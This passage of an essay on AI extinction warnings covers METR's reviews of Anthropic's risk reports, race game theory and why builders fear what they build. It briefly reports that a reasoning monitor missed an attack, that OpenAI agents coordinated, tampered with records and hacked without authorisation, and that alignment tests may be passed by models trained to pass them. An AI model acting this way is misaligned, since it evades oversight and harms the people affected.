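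METR's reviewers agreed that "low" was the best guess for the risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed this mainly to limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report, so this was a fairly light check.

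This is good news about the models of mid-2026, and it supports sceptics who say that today's AI is nowhere near able to destroy humanity. But if the risk is low mainly because models aren't capable enough, it will rise as they improve unless something else improves too. Anthropic's monitoring was not ready to offset that rise. A new monitor the company tried, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen did catch such behaviour.

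In November METR also examined the risk that AI would speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That may be true, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

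### How far a good record on capability goes

| Claim and date | Kind | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 was too risky to release in full (February 2019) | Capability now | Failed: OpenAI itself found no strong evidence of misuse |
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs (May 2025) | Capability soon, and its effect on jobs | Far from borne out, but open until May 2030 |
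| Mythos Preview could find dangerous flaws (April 2026) | Capability now | Borne out by Mozilla and the AI Security Institute |
| A swarm could take over the internet (September 2026) | Capability soon | Untested until 2027 |
| People could permanently lose control of AI, or die out | Loss of control | Untested |

The builders' record on capability has improved since GPT-2, but it supports their fear of extinction only in part. For AI to take control, it would have to be capable enough and act against people's wishes, and people would have to fail to stop it. Suppose one person sees a 50 percent chance that AI becomes capable enough, and a 10 percent chance that the other two conditions are met if it does. That person puts the risk at 5 percent, and would raise it to 10 percent on becoming certain about capability. Someone who gave the other two conditions a 0.1 percent chance would go from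 0.05 to 0.1 percent. Both estimates double, but they still differ by a factor of a hundred.

The incidents of 2026 also bear on that second figure, because models did harmful things nobody had asked for. Anthropic found no sign that its own models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI's agents did coordinate with each other, and they tampered with records, which is more worrying. But a few days of unauthorised hacking is much less serious than a permanent loss of control, and researchers don't know how to extrapolate from one to the other with any confidence.

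Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, takes seriously both the claims of danger and the charge that they were exaggerated. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one we get. A month later, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) said that "nascent" was a generous description of the science of loss-of-control risk. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to seize control, and a good score on an alignment test may only show that the model learned in training to pass it.

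The jobs forecast is the one case here where we can compare a capability with its predicted effect on society, and so far the effect has been smaller and slower than predicted. That is a reason to be careful with other forecasts that move quickly from what AI can do to what will happen. But replacing workers takes time because companies have to decide to do it, reorganise offices and sign contracts. An escaped agent doesn't need anyone to adopt it, so slow change in employment is only weak evidence that a loss of control would also be slow.

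## Why people build what they say they fear

Anthropic keeps training models of a kind that its chief executive and its head of alignment science both call dangerous. To many people, this shows that the warnings can't be serious. When Coxon resigned from the company in September 2026, he wrote that people often respond to talk of extinction by asking, "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" The objection has two premises:

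1. Anyone who believed that their work might well kill everyone would stop doing it.
2. The builders have not stopped.

If both premises are true, the builders don't believe what they say. The second is largely true, despite Anthropic's six-week delay, so the argument depends on the first.

The objection also has a moral form, stated in the title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. It doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and it is harsher on sincere builders than on insincere ones, because knowingly risking everyone's life is much worse than exaggerating in an advert.

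Some people do build what they fear. The Manhattan Project's scientists feared the atomic bomb but built it because they thought Germany would otherwise build it first. Others don't fear the outcome. David Krueger told Canadian MPs that some people in the AI industry would like AI to replace humanity and see this as the next step in evolution, according to openparliament.ca. People can also accept a belief without acting on it, like a man who knows he will die but never writes a will. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI were like this.

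People for whom the first premise is true tend to leave, as Coxon did. Most of those who stay have found a reason to carry on, usually that somebody else would build AI anyway.

### The race argument

Amodei wrote in September that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or put the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A patient may sensibly accept a risky operation for the sake of a cure, but most of the people whom AI puts at risk have not agreed to that risk.

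The part about rivals is easier to see with numbers, all of them invented. Suppose two companies are building AI that will be worth 100 in total if nothing goes terribly wrong. If they move at the same speed, they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Both believe that the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent if both slow down, 20 percent if one races and 30 percent if both race. Multiplying each company's share by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe gives these payoffs:

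| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 47.5, B gets 47.5 | A gets 16, B gets 64 |
| A races | A gets 64, B gets 16 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

Each company gets 47.5 if both slow down and 35 if both race, so both would prefer that everyone slow down. But A gets more by racing whether B slows down (64 against 47.5) or races (35 against 16), and the same is true for B. So both race, and accept what they sincerely believe is a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

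In this example, a company loses only its share of the market in a catastrophe. Anyone who really fears extinction must think it is far worse than earning nothing, so let D be the extra harm. If B races, A now gets 35 − 0.3D by racing and 16 − 0.2D by slowing, so slowing is better once D is above 190. An executive who thinks extinction is more than about twice as bad as winning the whole market is good should slow down even if the other company races, so the objection seems to hold after all. If D is between 110 and 190, each company would slow if the other did but race if the other raced, so they would keep an agreement to slow down without anyone enforcing it.

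But this assumes that A can cut the risk from 30 to 20 percent by slowing down. If B would be just as dangerous without A, the risk stays at 30 percent whether or not A slows down, and A should race however frightened it is. If B is more careless and takes the lead, the risk might rise to 35 percent. Then the more A fears extinction, the more reason it has to race. So to tell whether a builder would stop, we need to know what he thinks would happen if he did, as well as how frightened he is.

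*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a more detailed version of the race, in which companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Two companies that always choose safety get 59 each, while two that never do get 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin from the risk they have built up. Always choosing safety is better for both once the chance of ruin passes about 13 percent, yet the unsafe choice still yields more in every round.

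*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising companies that can vary their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone, and no equilibrium keeps two evenly matched companies at a safe pace permanently. This suggests a reason to warn other than panic or marketing. A frightened builder whose rivals see little danger might get them to slow down by convincing them that the danger is greater than they think.

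### A careful company at the front

Anthropic's leaders say their rivals would build AI anyway. They also think a careful company at the front makes its rivals more careful, an effect Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". This works partly through hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up.

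Some evidence beyond his own account supports this. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. But the British government had also been asking the companies for such policies, so the later ones can't be credited to Anthropic alone.

Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits, when asked what attracted them to Anthropic, say whatever they think it wants to hear, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts people. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can influence its rivals this way from second place. That weakens the case for being at the front. Anthropic would still need models good enough for rivals to care what it does, and nobody has measured whether its good example outweighs how much it speeds up AI development.

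### What the race argument permits

Every company in the race can use this argument, and each one that acts on it makes it more convincing to the others, because progress at Anthropic gives OpenAI a reason to hurry and vice versa. Coxon called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble" and wrote that anyone who tries to solve alignment at such speed should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better way.

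In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026), the philosopher Michael LaBossiere argues that a neighbour whose project might blow up the whole street can't defend himself by saying that somebody else would otherwise do the same, because the street could stop them both. This is a good reply to the claim that building AI is morally acceptable, but a weaker one to a company deciding what to do tomorrow, since the company can't stop its rivals by itself.

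*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the payoffs instead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a company or country can't treat its opponents' behaviour as fixed. In the example above, suppose B slows 80 percent of the time if it sees A slow, but only 10 percent if it sees A race. A then expects a payoff of 41.2 from slowing and 37.9 from racing, so it should slow even if it cares only about its market share.

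This works only if B can see that A has slowed. That is a good argument for embedded evaluators, who could confirm the slowdown. B would also have to care, and Amodei doubts that an authoritarian government would.

Stanciuc describes the situation as a trap rather than hypocrisy. Krueger broadly agrees, but thinks the executives are wrong to believe they can't escape it. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and governments could restrict access to them.

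Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog. The post argues that his agreement changed nothing, because he accepted the danger and then restated the reason for building. This is partly fair, since Amodei rejects a temporary ban on improving models, which Coxon thought might be needed to prevent a global race. But Amodei also asked for coordination between companies, the usual way out of a prisoner's dilemma, and Coxon supports that too.

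The commitments in September's White House accord are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Promises that nobody enforces don't change the payoffs in the table, so each company would still get 64 by breaking its word while the other kept it.

### Selection

The race argument explains why someone who fears AI might build it, but not why so many AI developers fear it. The same belief may lead people both to fear AI and to build it.

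In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people who could start an AI company, 1,000 expect AI to become immensely powerful, and half of those fear a catastrophe. The other 9,000 expect nothing special from AI and don't fear it. If 2 percent of the 1,000 and 0.1 percent of the 9,000 start companies, there will be 29 founders, ten of whom fear a catastrophe. People with that fear make up 34 percent of the founders, compared with 5 percent of the original 10,000, even though starting a company changed nobody's mind.

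The dates fit this explanation well. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), Amodei joined a long discussion about how to reduce the danger from superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Another participant was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for more than twenty years. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei already worried that competing companies would neglect safety, and he hoped to get them to cooperate.

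But Yudkowsky had the same fear and did not start an AI company. He and Nate Soares say they advised Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI. The founders must therefore also have believed they could build AI well, and selection can produce that belief too. Suppose building is a mistake, and ten groups each have a 10 percent chance of honestly concluding otherwise. The chance that at least one builds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The group that goes ahead will be unusually optimistic about its own carefulness, even if all ten thought hard before deciding.

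### Motivated reasoning

People can also talk themselves into a belief that suits them. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people look harder for reasons to believe what they want to believe, though they still need reasons that would persuade a fair-minded person. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of people bargain over a lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. When people learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards.

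Builders may find fear of AI appealing because it is flattering to think that the fate of humanity depends on their work. But the fear is also painful, and Bengio has described how he leaned towards reassuring arguments for years because of that pain. Motivated reasoning could therefore make builders either more or less afraid.

Self-interest is easier to suspect in the beliefs that turn fear into a reason to build than in the fear itself. It is very convenient for someone who runs Anthropic to think that nobody can stop AI, that careful companies should lead and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he wasn't worried enough to put off selling shares. He compares Amodei to the effective altruists, who by his account bought themselves a castle after setting out to do as much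 good as possible.

Convenient beliefs can still be true. Amodei wanted companies to cooperate years before he co-founded Anthropic, so the idea can't have come from his commercial interest in it.

### Professional bias

Experts may also overrate their own field because they work on it all day and talk mostly to colleagues who do the same. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* describes what the journalist Alex Reisner heard at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Bengio discussed how future AI might deceive people or help someone manipulate public opinion, but not how fake videos already affect public opinion. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a talk on whether researchers were having the wrong nightmares. When someone objected that everybody already knew about problems such as chatbot addiction, she replied that she kept hearing about mass unemployment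 and extinction instead.

This shows what researchers like to talk about, but not that they are wrong about extinction. A doctor who talks about a patient's tumour and ignores his bad knee may have her priorities right. This explanation also fits LeCun poorly, because he has worked in the field as long as Bengio and isn't worried.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What we would expect | Evidence so far |
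|---|---|---|
| Selection | Builders were afraid before they had a stake in AI | Amodei was by 2013 and Altman by 2015 |
| Motivated reasoning | People find the race argument more convincing after they join a company, and less after they leave | Coxon rejects it, but that may be why he left |
| Professional bias | AI researchers with nothing to sell are more worried than equally well-informed outsiders | Many academics are worried, but it's hard to find such outsiders |
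| Marketing | Executives are calmer in private than in public | Coxon heard the opposite |

Coxon's account of what people say in private is useful because few outsiders hear these conversations. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. If so, they understate their beliefs in public, which advertisers don't usually do. But this is one person's account, and he didn't name the people he described.

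Alexander also cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence against the idea that company money creates the fear. It doesn't rule out professional bias, because everyone in the survey was an AI researcher. Alexander also says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who never worked at one. That would count against the idea that worried people are especially drawn to the companies, though they could still be drawn to the field. But he doesn't give comparable figures for company staff.

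A better study would question the same people privately every year, starting before they applied for jobs at AI companies, and would include those who turned down an offer. If their fear was there at the start and didn't change, selection would explain it. If they came to think that stopping was impossible only after they received shares, motivated reasoning would be much more likely. Both explanations can also be true, since someone might join Anthropic because he is afraid, then slowly find its reasons for building more convincing than he should.

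### What a motive can show

Even if one of these explanations is right, it doesn't tell us whether AI is dangerous. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but he was right about benzene. LaBossiere similarly argues that AI executives could be lying about the danger and still turn out to be right.

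In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that we can learn a little from a chief executive's motives about how far to trust that executive. But they argue that whether talking about danger is profitable has no bearing on how real the danger is. They ask people to look at the arguments about how very intelligent machines would behave.

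Anyone can check an argument without trusting the person who made it, so a company's interest doesn't affect whether its argument is right. But when Anthropic describes what its models did in a private test, most of us can't repeat the test and have to decide whether to take its word. A company's interest matters for testimony like this, because the company might have given the same account even if something else had happened.

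People often take this too far. If someone would make a claim whether or not it was true, their making it isn't evidence for or against it. So if every one of Amodei's warnings were an advert, we should ignore them and think AI exactly as dangerous as we had reason to think before he spoke.

### Judging the source when you can't judge the argument

Most people can't fully follow Yudkowsky and Soares's advice. Their case takes several chapters, it depends on disputed claims about how training shapes a model's goals, and experts who have read it disagree. LaBossiere, who has debated the subject since the 1980s, says he isn't qualified to calculate the risk. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it can be more rational to rely on experts than to think for yourself about something you don't understand.

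Laypeople still have to decide which experts to trust. In 2001 another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, listed five things that can help them decide: how well the experts argue their case against each other, how many other experts agree with them, their qualifications, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right before. Motives therefore matter on his view, but only as one of the five.

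Qualifications don't help much in deciding whom to believe about AI, because Hinton and Bengio, who warn of the danger, shared the same prize as LeCun, who doubts it. Financial interests don't clearly make the sceptics more credible either. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander, and Jensen Huang sells the chips. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of reasons for doubting the danger, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) say they can't in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has a hidden motive. Agreement among experts gives the worried side some support, but less than the number of names suggests. If a thousand researchers are afraid because of the same argument, a flaw in that argument would make all of them wrong.

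Yudkowsky and Soares use this method too. They ask people to ignore the executives' motives, then point out that a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist and many people without a corporate interest are also worried. This answers the charge that the fear comes only from companies. But one of their examples is Lina Khan, who as chair of the Federal Trade Commission suggested a 15 percent chance that AI will kill everyone. She is a lawyer, so her estimate is very weak evidence about AI.

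Politicians have drawn opposite conclusions from the builders' warnings. Senator Bernie Sanders, who planned a bill to pause AI development, says that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity (Huamani 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). David Sacks takes similar statements as a sign that the companies want something. Sanders can reasonably give the admissions some weight, but they don't show whether a pause would work.

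LaBossiere tries to avoid the question of who is right. He thinks that if your neighbour insists his project could kill the whole street, you should stop him even though he may be mistaken, because you don't know that he is. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, similarly think that the executives may be self-serving but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. This is sensible when the stakes are so high. But a rule that stopped only the companies that admitted to a danger would give the others a reason to deny it, as tobacco companies did for decades. Any test a government uses would have to apply equally to a company that says its models are perfectly safe.
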